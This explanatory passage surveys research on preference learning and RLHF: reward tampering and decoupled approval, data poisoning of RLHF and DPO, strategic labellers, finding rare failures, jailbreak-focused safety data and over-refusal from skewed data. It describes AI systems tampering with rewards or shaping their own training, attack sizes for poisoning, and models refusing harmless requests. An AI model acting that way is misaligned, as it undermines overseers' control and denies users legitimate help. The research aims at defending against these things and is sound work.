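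In standard RLHF, the language model trains against a fixed reward model, so nothing it writes at that stage can change how responses are scored. A system has an incentive to influence the scoring when it chooses the queries, learns the reward from the answers and is also optimised for that reward. A language model that could recognise training might also influence the outcome through the responses it tries, since training can reinforce only responses that occur.

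### Separating questions from actions

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action a system takes from the action it requests feedback on. Suppose a useful action deserves a score of 1, and a tampering action deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the system receives. A standard system gets feedback on the action it just took, so it receives 1 for being useful and 10 for tampering, and it learns to tamper.

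In decoupled approval, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to score the other. Suppose the useful action would normally score 1 and tampering 0, but carrying out tampering adds 10 to whichever score is given. The scores are then 1 and 0 if the system carries out the useful action, and 11 and 10 if it tampers. The useful action scores one point more in both cases, so training favours it. In a simulated 3D environment, standard algorithms learned to tamper and decoupled ones did not.

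The guarantee holds only if tampering shifts all scores equally, so it fails if tampering persuades the supervisor that tampering is good. The supervisor must also judge the long-term consequences of each proposed action correctly. The random shifts of 10 points add noise, so learning probably takes more feedback.

Chatbot training with pairwise comparisons already has some of this protection. The labeller sees both responses before choosing, and anything that raises both scores equally cancels out. The remaining danger is influence that favours one of the two responses.

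### Errors that the learner's own data hide

Self-generated data can also mislead a learner even when nothing in its training rewards manipulation. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied a language model whose better answers tended to contain an irrelevant keyword. They created this link deliberately, and nobody knows how often similar links arise in ordinary training.

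In 41% of comparisons between the model's responses, only the preferred response contained the keyword, while in 0.1% only the rejected one did. The labels came from a language model judge, but people produced a similar pattern (36% and 1.3%). When two responses were otherwise similar, the judge chose the one without the keyword 79% of the time. Even so, both DPO and reinforcement learning raised the share of responses with the keyword from 19% to nearly 100%.

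The data lacked good answers without the keyword because this model rarely wrote them. An active learner that selects among the model's own responses can't ask about missing answers, but a teacher who suspects the problem can write some. In a version where answers with and without the keyword were about equally good, the keyword didn't become more common.

Changing the reward model was less successful. Two designs meant to resist such shortcuts limited the keyword to 59% and 67% of responses, but the trained models beat the starting model only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third design, the win rate exceeded 90%, but the keyword appeared in every response.

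Optimising a language model against a flawed reward model makes a small average error much larger. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales, where r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose all responses are equally good, but the reward model overrates 1% of them by 3 units, so its average error on responses from the starting model is 0.03. If β is 0.5, optimisation makes the overrated responses e⁶, or about 400, times as likely relative to the rest, and their share rises from 1% to 80%. This is one way win rates can rise while benchmark accuracy falls.

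### Searching for errors with a game

Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use this same optimisation pressure to look for errors. They set up a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before responding. A language model called the leader answers a prompt. A second one, the follower, reads the answer and writes an alternative. Five preference models, trained on different prompts, then predict which response is better. Training pushes the follower to make their predictions vary as much as possible and the leader to make them vary as little as possible:

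min over leaders, max over followers, of the average variance of the predictions

The game also penalizes both players for moving away from their starting models, which guarantees exactly one solution. In that solution, the follower multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(variance/τ), where τ is the strength of the follower's penalty. This is the RLHF formula with disagreement in place of reward.

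Disagreement among the models was a useful but incomplete guide to error. Formenti and colleagues tested the five models on 37,614 new comparisons, with a language model supplying the correct labels. The models' average prediction was right 92% of the time on the 10% of comparisons where they disagreed least, and 59% of the time on the 10% where they disagreed most. It was wrong on 24% of all comparisons, so the 10% with the most disagreement contained only about 17% of the errors, and an active learner that requested labels only for those comparisons would miss the other 83%.

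The game made errors easier to find. Formenti and colleagues flagged a comparison if its disagreement was high enough to rank in the top tenth of the starting models' comparisons. Training raised the share of comparisons that were both flagged and wrong from 4.4% to 9.6%, while the total share of wrong predictions fell from 34.3% to 19.4%. The flags therefore covered about half of the errors on the trained players' responses, compared with about an eighth of those on the starting models' responses.

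The leader has to adapt too. A follower trained against a fixed leader was worse at following instructions, perhaps because it had learned to use odd responses to cause disagreement. The experiments used small models and no human labels, and Formenti and colleagues leave open whether training on the comparisons they found would improve the preference models.

### Random audits

When all five models make the same mistake, they agree with each other, so checking for disagreement won't reveal it. The simplest safeguard is to have people label some comparisons drawn at random, without input from the learner. Estimating an error rate of 24% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 785 labels. At the price per label that Liu, Zeng and colleagues estimated for their curated data, those labels would cost $80 to $550.

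Finding a particular kind of error can take more labels. If the error affects a share p of comparisons, an audit needs about 3/p labels for a 95% chance of including at least one case. That is 300 labels for an error that affects 1% of comparisons and 3,000 for one that affects 0.1%. Most audit labels will only confirm what the model already predicts, so they are usually less useful for training than well-chosen queries.

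Developers should repeat the audit after training, using the new model's responses. In the example where training raised the share of overrated responses from 1% to 80%, a random sample of 50 responses from the starting model has only a 40% chance of including an overrated one, while a random sample of two from the trained model has a 96% chance.

But checking labels isn't always enough. In the keyword experiment, an auditor could have agreed with nearly every label. To catch the problem, the auditor would have had to notice that the keyword was becoming more common.

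### Poisoning as teaching

Poisoning is teaching by a hostile teacher, so the teaching dimension is also the size of the smallest attack guaranteed to work on a learner with no other data.

*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* derives such counts for RLHF and DPO. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the policy has a similarly simple form. The attacker knows everything about the learner and its data, and can construct a pair of responses with any desired difference in features. The attacker can add comparisons but can't change existing ones.

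If an RLHF learner has no other data, λ‖w‖²/0.28 comparisons, rounded up, are enough for an attacker to teach it the policy the attacker wants. This number comes from Liu and Zhu's formula for teaching logistic regression. Here w is a set of reward weights that makes that policy optimal, and λ is the penalty on large weights.

For DPO, the count is about λD²/0.28, where D is the distance between the target policy's parameters and the starting model's. With λ = 0.5 and D² = 10, the count is 18, and doubling D raises it to 72. The paper concludes that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the starting model.

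The size of this difference depends on β, because a small β lets a small change in reward cause a large change in behaviour. If both methods use the same features, the reward weights that produce a given policy have length βD. With β = 0.1 and D² = 10, ‖w‖² is 0.1, so poisoning RLHF takes one comparison, while poisoning DPO takes 18. But the calculation applies the same penalty λ to parameters on different scales, so it is weak evidence that DPO is safer in practice.

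The results are less informative when the learner also has honest data. With n honest comparisons and single responses, the upper bound for RLHF becomes

(λ‖w‖² + 2n‖w‖) / 0.28

For n = 1,000 and ‖w‖² = 10, this is about 22,700, although a real attack might need far fewer. The lower bound for DPO subtracts n, so it is negative here and therefore uninformative.

Hahm and colleagues got a more worrying result when they took an ordinary dataset and added comparisons in which only the preferred response had the keyword. When these comparisons made up 5% of the data, using the resulting reward model to select responses spread the keyword about as much as when all the data came from the skewed model.

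The attacks in the proofs repeat one comparison many times, so removing duplicates would block them in that form. But it would also remove honest repeats, which learners need when labels are noisy. An attacker could also vary the wording so that the repeats are not exact duplicates.

A teacher can also mislead a learner with labels that are all correct, for instance by selecting only comparisons in which the preferred answer is longer. Checking the labels will not reveal this, and having someone else label the examples protects only against false labels.

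Using several teachers limits how much any one of them controls. With four teachers who contribute equally, a hostile one supplies 25% of the data. It takes 20 teachers to reduce that to 5%, the share that was enough to spread the keyword. Developers could also train a separate reward model on each teacher's examples and look for one that behaves differently, but each model would have much less data.

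### Labellers who misreport

Labellers can influence the result even when they can't choose the examples. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show how labellers can gain by exaggerating. Suppose one labeller cares only about accuracy and another only about clarity. Response A has 0.5 units of each, while response B has 0.75 units of accuracy and none of clarity. A system that adds up their preferences chooses A, because its total value is 1, compared with 0.75 for B.

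If the first labeller pretends to dislike clarity as much as they like accuracy, the two reports about clarity cancel out and the system chooses B. The first labeller's benefit rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second's falls from 0.5 to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, one such labeller can make the policy almost arbitrarily bad by exaggerating about a feature that matters to nobody.

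A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof RLHF method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit for k labellers. They treat choosing a response as an election. By a classic theorem of voting theory, a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, and both can be very bad for everyone else.

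Ordinary RLHF can still be strategyproof under some conditions. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, assume that labellers always choose the response they prefer and that the training questions match the ones the model will face in use. Training on pooled labels then has the same effect on each person's welfare, on average, as answering each question the way a randomly chosen labeller would. In the example above, the model would choose A and B half the time each. The first labeller already votes for B, so exaggerating gains them nothing. The total benefit is 0.875, which is less than the maximum possible.

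Both conditions matter. With a gap of 0.25, an honest first labeller under the Bradley-Terry model would choose B only 56% of the time, and could gain by choosing B every time. Active learning breaks the other condition because it is designed to select different questions from the ones users will ask.

Random choice can also lead to much worse outcomes when a minority cares strongly about something and the majority leans slightly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the loss relative to the best outcome has no upper limit. But the loss was limited in four datasets of human choices, which covered kidney allocation, food distribution, chatbot responses and trolley problems.

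### Making misreporting less profitable

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose fitting separate reward weights for each labeller and taking the median weight for each feature. Suppose three labellers give clarity weights of 0, 1 and 1. If the first reports −1 instead, the average falls from 0.67 to 0.33, but the median stays at 1. The method also allows for uncertainty by choosing the policy that does best in the worst case across the plausible medians.

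The median ignores how strongly people feel. If three labellers' true weights for a feature are 0, 0 and 10, the median gives it no weight. The guarantee also requires that policies can produce every combination of features within some range, which real language models may not be able to do. Each labeller must provide many labels, because halving the possible gain from misreporting takes about four times as many. Those comparisons must also cover the range of possible policies, so a selection rule that gives each person comparisons on only a narrow topic weakens the protection.

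Another weakness of taking the median separately for each prompt is that labellers can all settle on an arbitrary answer that isn't what they prefer (Hao and Duan, 2024, *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*). Once the others agree, no one person can move the median, so nobody gains by changing their answer. The total loss can then grow in proportion to time. Hao and Duan instead adjust each labeller's weight over time according to accuracy.

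Developers can test an aggregation rule by searching for lies that benefit the person telling them, but the search has to be thorough. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes learned auction rules that seemed to encourage honest bidding during training but failed when researchers searched harder for ways to cheat.

Another option is to pay labellers for honesty. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that can encourage truthful answers even when nobody can check them directly. These schemes make labelling more expensive, and they may not work on someone who cares more about the model's behaviour than about the money.

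Developers can also screen labellers. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users responses from two models, one known to be better, and giving less weight to users who often prefer the weaker model. If careful users choose the better model 80% of the time and careless ones choose at random, requiring 14 correct choices out of 20 would exclude 94% of the careless users and 9% of the careful ones. But a strategic labeller could answer these easy comparisons honestly and still lie about more important ones.

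Screening can also change whose preferences the model learns. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent annotators from preference data. This reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Some of the excluded answers were presumably careless, but others may have come from people who found the questions difficult or understood them differently.

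## Finding rare cases

A dishonest labeller can only distort the comparisons they are given. If no comparison covers a certain kind of request, the trained model's behaviour on those requests depends on how it generalises from others. Some of the rarest requests are also the most serious, such as a plea for help in an emergency or an attempt to get instructions for a weapon.

### Why a learner doesn't ask about what it has never met

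Suppose a classifier has to detect hate speech on web pages, and none of the first 1,000 labelled pages contains any. The classifier can fit these labels perfectly by answering "no" with high confidence every time. If it gives a hateful page a 0.1% chance of being positive, the uncertainty measure p(1 − p) is about 0.001, compared with 0.25 for a page at even odds. A rule that selects uncertain pages will pass over the hateful one. Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* that a standard classifier can't be uncertain about a class it has never observed. An ensemble trained on the same 1,000 pages may miss such a class too.

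A more careful learner would keep every hypothesis that fits the data, including those in which some unseen group of pages is positive. But it would then be about equally unsure everywhere, so it would have no reason to look in one place rather than another.

Optimal design rules favour comparisons with unfamiliar features, so a learner that follows one could select a new kind of request if the features it uses captured the difference. But most unfamiliar requests are unfamiliar in harmless ways. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, make a similar objection to methods that look for new clusters in the data. They argue that the common class is often so diverse that such a method can explore it at length without finding a rare case.

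### Blind search on a line

Suh and colleagues use intervals to work out how many extra queries a learner needs when it doesn't know where the positive points are. The points from 0 to 1 are negative except in one interval, which in this example is 0.01 wide, and the learner's total error must be at most 0.001. The learner first queries 1/2, then 1/4 and 3/4, then the odd eighths, and so on until it hits a positive point. This search takes at most 2 divided by the width, or 200 queries. That is a general bound, and 127 queries are enough for this width because the queried points are then only 1/128 apart. The learner then finds the ends of the interval with two binary searches, one in each direction from the positive point, which together take at most 2 × log₂(2/0.001), or about 22 queries.

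| Who chooses the examples | Labels needed, at most |
|---|---|
| The learner alone | 200 + 22 = 222 |
| A teacher gives one positive example, then the learner takes over | 1 + 22 = 23 |
| A teacher gives a full teaching set | 4 |

A teacher must know exactly where each positive region begins and ends to give a full teaching set. But a single positive example already removes about 90% of the effort, and anyone who has seen a positive case can supply one. This is why the bound for shared control improves so much when a teacher gives one example from each positive region.

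The number of queries saved grows as the target gets smaller. With a width of 0.001 and a precision of 0.0001, blind search can take 2,000 queries, while the binary searches need about 29. The saving grows even faster with the number of dimensions. For a box whose narrowest side is 0.1 in a six-dimensional space, the bound on blind search is 2/0.1⁶, or 2 million queries.

Random selection has the same difficulty. If a kind of request occurs once in 100,000 prompts, the chance that 10,000 random prompts contain at least one is

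1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

A developer could collect many more prompts, since only labels are expensive. A million logged prompts would contain about ten such requests. The learner would still have to select those ten for labelling without any information about what they look like.

### Paying people to search

Attenberg and Provost encountered this problem at AdSafe Media, a company that helped advertisers keep their ads off pages with objectionable content, such as adult material or hate speech. Between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million was objectionable, depending on the category. They proposed guided learning, in which people look for examples of each class, for instance with a search engine, instead of labelling pages that the model selects.

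The study compared guided learning with active learning on six text datasets, which had between 20 and 200 negative examples for every positive one. One active learner selected the pages it was least certain about. Another used disagreement among several models, with extra weight on the rare class. Guided learning supplied equal numbers of positive and negative examples, without trying to choose informative ones. It still improved the classifier much faster than either active method, although on one dataset its advantage faded as more data was added.

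On a collection of newsgroup posts, uncertainty sampling did well at first and then stalled, because whole groups of positive posts lay among those the model confidently classified as negative. The learner reached them only after it had used up the posts it classified less confidently. Attenberg and Provost also varied the ratio of negatives to positives in one dataset. At 10,000 to 1, neither random selection nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find a single positive example in 10,000 labels.

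Searching usually takes longer than labelling, so they repeated the comparison with the cost of finding an example set at between half and 16 times the cost of a label. On the newsgroup posts, the two approaches did equally well when finding an example cost about eight times as much as labelling one. When they paid online workers to find several hundred rare pages, each page cost only about twice as much to find as to label. The price would presumably rise once the workers had found the easiest pages.

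A hybrid did better than either method at the break-even price. It began with search, tracked the gain in accuracy per unit of spending, and switched to uncertainty sampling when the gains became small. By then the classifier could roughly locate the positives, and the learner's queries could refine the boundary.

However, Attenberg and Provost simulated search in these experiments by drawing at random from positives that already had labels, which assumes that a searcher is as likely to find an obscure case as an obvious one. The experiments therefore measured how valuable a representative set of positives is, but did not test whether people can produce one.

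Levonian, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-offs in Sampling and Search for Early-stage Interactive Text Classification*, came closer to testing that. They asked five data scientists for search queries that would find certain kinds of Amazon reviews, then simulated a user who ran those queries until two positive reviews turned up. The rarest class, reviews of films and television, made up 6% of the data. The table gives the classifier's F1 score after 200 labels. (F1 is high only if the classifier finds most positives and raises few false alarms.)

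| How the other reviews were selected | No search | Simulated ideal search | Human queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| By uncertainty | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The human queries worked at least as well as the idealised search, even though the queries "cinema" and "Rotten tomatoes" found no positive reviews. On three more common classes, searching made almost no difference. Uncertainty sampling without search also did far better than random selection with search. This suggests that a class making up 6% of the data is common enough for an active learner to find mostly by itself, but harmful requests to a chatbot can be thousands of times rarer.

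### Asking for a counterexample

A person who searches for examples can also take the learner's current hypotheses into account. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) studies a learner that can make two kinds of request. LABEL asks for the label of a point the learner has chosen. SEARCH asks for a labelled example that every hypothesis in the learner's version space gets wrong. Such an example shows that the learner has missed something substantial, whereas a counterexample to just one hypothesis might lie right beside that hypothesis's boundary and reveal little.

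The learner starts with the single hypothesis that nothing is positive. The first SEARCH returns a positive example, and the learner moves on to intervals that contain it, using LABEL queries to find the ends. If the target has a second interval, a later SEARCH reveals it and the learner moves on to pairs of intervals. For a target with k intervals and a permitted error of ε, the learner makes at most k + log₂(1/ε) searches, or about 13 for three intervals and an error of 0.001. The number of labels grows only with powers of log(1/ε). Without SEARCH, even a single interval can require a number of labels proportional to 1/ε.

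This result depends on a counterexample's label matching the best hypothesis available to the learner, so the label can't be a noisy answer about a doubtful case. Beygelzimer and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because the person chooses the example and can pick one whose label is clear.

The definition of SEARCH includes a stronger assumption, that it returns nothing only if no counterexample exists, but people can't guarantee this. If a searcher overlooks the third interval, the learner will treat the failed search as proof, ask no questions about that region and end up mislabeling every point in it.

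### Searching from one known example

Hartford and colleagues automate the search. Their task is to identify which sense of a word a sentence uses when one sense is much rarer than the other. On the internet, for example, "bass" refers to music far more often than to a fish. A dictionary supplies one example sentence for each sense. A language model turns every sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar uses of the word have similar embeddings. The learner samples sentences for labelling, favouring those whose embeddings are close to the dictionary example's, until it has found each sense. It then switches to uncertainty sampling.

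The method was tested on 21 words in Reddit comments. When a word's common meaning appeared 200 times as often as its rare one, accuracy after 100 labels was 11% higher than with random selection and 5% higher than with ordinary active learning. The method improved results for about two thirds of the words and did not worsen them for the rest. The gains shrank at the most extreme imbalances, where the rare meaning was hard to find even with an example to start from.

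A rare sense may not occur in the data at all, so the learner also needs a rule for when to stop searching. It estimates how common each sense is and stops searching for a sense once its frequency is very probably below a chosen threshold. The search draws some sentences more often than random sampling would, so the estimate has to correct for this. Suppose the learner draws 1,000 sentences and 100 of them use the fish sense, but each of those 100 was 50 times as likely to be drawn as it would be at random. Each then counts as 1/50 of a sentence, so the estimated frequency is 2 in 1,000.

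A developer could apply the same method to preference data. A person would write one prompt of a worrying kind, and the system would search its logs for similar prompts and send them for comparison. The teacher would supply the first case and the learner would find the others, much as in the interval example.

### Rare cases in RLHF

A language model's failure can be rare because the request that triggers it is rare, or because the model seldom gives the bad response to a common request. Red-teamers look for both kinds of failure by writing prompts designed to make a model fail.

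*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) automates the search for rare responses that a reward model scores wrongly. A language model trained to give preferred answers writes a new response to an existing prompt. At each step, it considers its most likely next words and favours those that the reward model scores low. If the finished response scores below the original rejected response, the reward model has probably made a mistake, and the pair becomes a new training example. A second language model, trained on reversed preferences, produces bad responses with high scores in the same way.

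The search starts from the 5% of comparisons that the reward model ranks most confidently, which an active learner that selects for uncertainty would never choose. In tests on two safety datasets, reward models trained on the extra pairs were generally more accurate when the test responses contained padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters, and they remained about as accurate on unaltered responses. Nobody relabelled the extra pairs, so the method relies on the first language model's answers being good.

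Two experiments from 2026 compare targeted with random safety data, although in both, the model learns to imitate good responses instead of learning from comparisons. In the first, Li, Yu and colleagues (*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity down into many features that people can often interpret. They kept the features that were more active on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, then repeatedly picked the prompt that added the most new features per word. This greedy approach is similar to those used to build teaching sets.

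A model trained on 1,200 examples chosen this way gave unsafe responses to 8.9% of harmful prompts, averaged over six test sets, compared with 13.1% for a model trained on 1,200 random examples from the same collection. Most of the improvement came on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals. On one jailbreak test set, the unsafe share fell from 19.7% to 10.0%.

The second experiment, *DataRx* (2026), concerns models that lose some of their safety training when developers fine-tune them for a particular task. With randomly chosen safety examples mixed in, 59% of attacks succeeded against Llama 3 and 50% against Qwen 2.5. Selecting examples from the same dataset instead reduced these rates to 14% and 12%, but 62% of attacks on Mistral succeeded even with selected examples. Choosing the examples with the longest responses worked badly on all three models.

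Targeted selection looks much better in these results than in those of Oh and colleagues, who found that active selection rarely beat random selection in online DPO. One reason may be that they measured average win rates, which a request that occurs once in 100,000 prompts barely affects. None of these experiments directly tests targeted selection of rare cases in preference learning. A direct test would add targeted comparisons to one copy of a training set and the same number of random comparisons to another, then measure errors on one rare kind of request.

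A teacher may also find only a handful of real cases. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) studied how best to use so few examples to train probes, small classifiers that take a language model's internal activity as input. With one to ten positive examples, probes for spam and dishonesty performed better when trained with hundreds or thousands of negatives than with equal numbers of positives and negatives. The advantage nearly disappeared with 50 or more positives.

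Having a language model write one or two new positives for each real one helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Writing ten or twenty for each made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to learn the language model's style. Some of the new examples were also almost copies of one another. A teacher who has found three cases therefore can't simply generate a hundred more.

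### Forecasting behaviour that hasn't appeared yet

A developer may want to know how likely a rare failure is before anyone has seen it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt that seems safe in one trial may still have a one-in-a-million chance of producing that behaviour.

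Most of the danger comes from the few worst prompts, and larger samples contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probability among n prompts, p(n), roughly follows a power law:

−log p(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

C and k are constants estimated from the ten highest probabilities in the test. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst of 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about 2.7 for 10,000 prompts and 1.8 for 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%.

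Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts on Claude models with prompts that asked for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for 90,000 prompts based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The forecasts can also guide red-teaming. When Jones and colleagues used them to choose between many prompts from a cheaper model and fewer from a better one, they chose the more effective option 63% of the time, and 79% when the difference was large.

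Even if each prompt is unlikely to elicit a failure, the total risk can be high. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of eliciting a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

The method assumes that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts the model will receive in use. It can predict how bad the worst request of a familiar kind will be, but it can't reveal a kind of request that is missing from the test. Someone also has to specify the behaviour in advance.

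### Cases that nobody thinks of

People can search only for what they can imagine. Attenberg and Provost expected searchers to return to the obvious parts of a category and suggested steering searchers away from cases the model already recognises. They noticed an even stronger bias when they used fixed filters, such as lists of phrases, to find candidate pages. Test data collected through the same filter have the same gaps as the training data, so the classifier's score does not reveal them.

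Random samples don't depend on anyone's imagination, but they have to be large. About 9,900 random prompts are enough to give a developer a 95% chance of seeing every kind of request that makes up at least one in 1,000 prompts, since there can be at most 1,000 such kinds. (A formula from Hartford and colleagues would require 3 million, far more than necessary.) For kinds that make up one in 100,000, the same calculation gives about 1.4 million prompts. People couldn't read that many, but a model acting as judge could screen them. DIAG keeps some randomly chosen problems for a similar reason, though the evidence that they helped was weak.

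OpenAI did this on a smaller scale with roughly 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Five of its models each wrote a new final response to every conversation, and a judge checked the responses for 19 kinds of misbehaviour. A sample of this size has a 95% chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in about 33,000 conversations, if the judge recognises it. OpenAI notes that older public conversations may not produce the same failures as current private ones.

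Users can also reveal failures that no tester thought of. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to read real conversations and infer from users' reactions when a model has done something wrong. A complaint can give the developer a first positive example to use in searching for similar cases. But by then the failure has already reached a user, and users don't complain about errors they don't notice.

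### When rare cases take up too much of the data

A teacher who collects rare cases makes them look common. Suppose 1% of real requests are harmful, but a developer trains a classifier on equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. A certain phrase is four times as frequent in harmful requests as in harmless ones. In real use, the chance that a request with this phrase is harmful is

(4 × 1) / (4 × 1 + 1 × 99) ≈ 3.9%

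Because the classifier learned from balanced data, it estimates an 80% chance that a request containing the phrase is harmful. A system that refuses whenever this chance exceeds 50% will turn away about 25 harmless requests for every harmful one that contains the phrase. A developer who knows the real frequencies can easily correct this, either by dividing the classifier's odds of 4 to 1 by 99 or by weighting the training examples.

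Reweighting is less useful for a reward model. Each comparison involves two responses to the same prompt, so the Bradley-Terry loss does not estimate how common harmful prompts are. But if every prompt about poisons in the data is malicious and the preferred response is always a refusal, the reward model may generalise and favour refusals whenever poison comes up. A parent who asks which garden plants are toxic would then get no help. Reweighting cannot fix this because the data contains no harmless prompts about poisons to give more weight to.

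Li and colleagues tested the more direct remedy, which is to add harmless requests that look harmful. One language model rewrote harmless prompts until a safety filter objected to them, and another checked that they were still harmless. A professional reviewer judged 91% of a sample of 200 to be suitable. Li and colleagues then trained the same model on three sets of 2,400 examples:

| Training data | Unsafe responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful |
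|---|---|---|
| Only harmful prompts | 2.1% | 56.5% |
| Only harmless look-alikes | 27.4% | 18.1% |
| Half of each | 4.4% | 27.7% |

Replacing half of the harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes cut needless refusals by about half, while unsafe responses rose by 2.3 percentage points. Refusal rates would be much lower on everyday requests, since all the test prompts were meant to look suspicious. The mixed set has cases close to the boundary on both sides, like the two examples the teacher uses to show a threshold.

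Searching also distorts estimates of how well a model performs. In experiments by Levonian and colleagues, scores calculated from the labelled data initially overestimated performance when users had searched for some of the examples. With uncertainty sampling, the scores underestimated performance on most tasks. Drawing two of every ten examples at random and calculating the score only from those reduced the bias, but made the estimates noisier because they used fewer labels.

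The same applies to language models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes replaying past conversations with a new model to predict how often it will misbehave. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for prompts chosen to be challenging. Developers still need challenging prompts to find out what a model does in situations that almost never occur in ordinary traffic.
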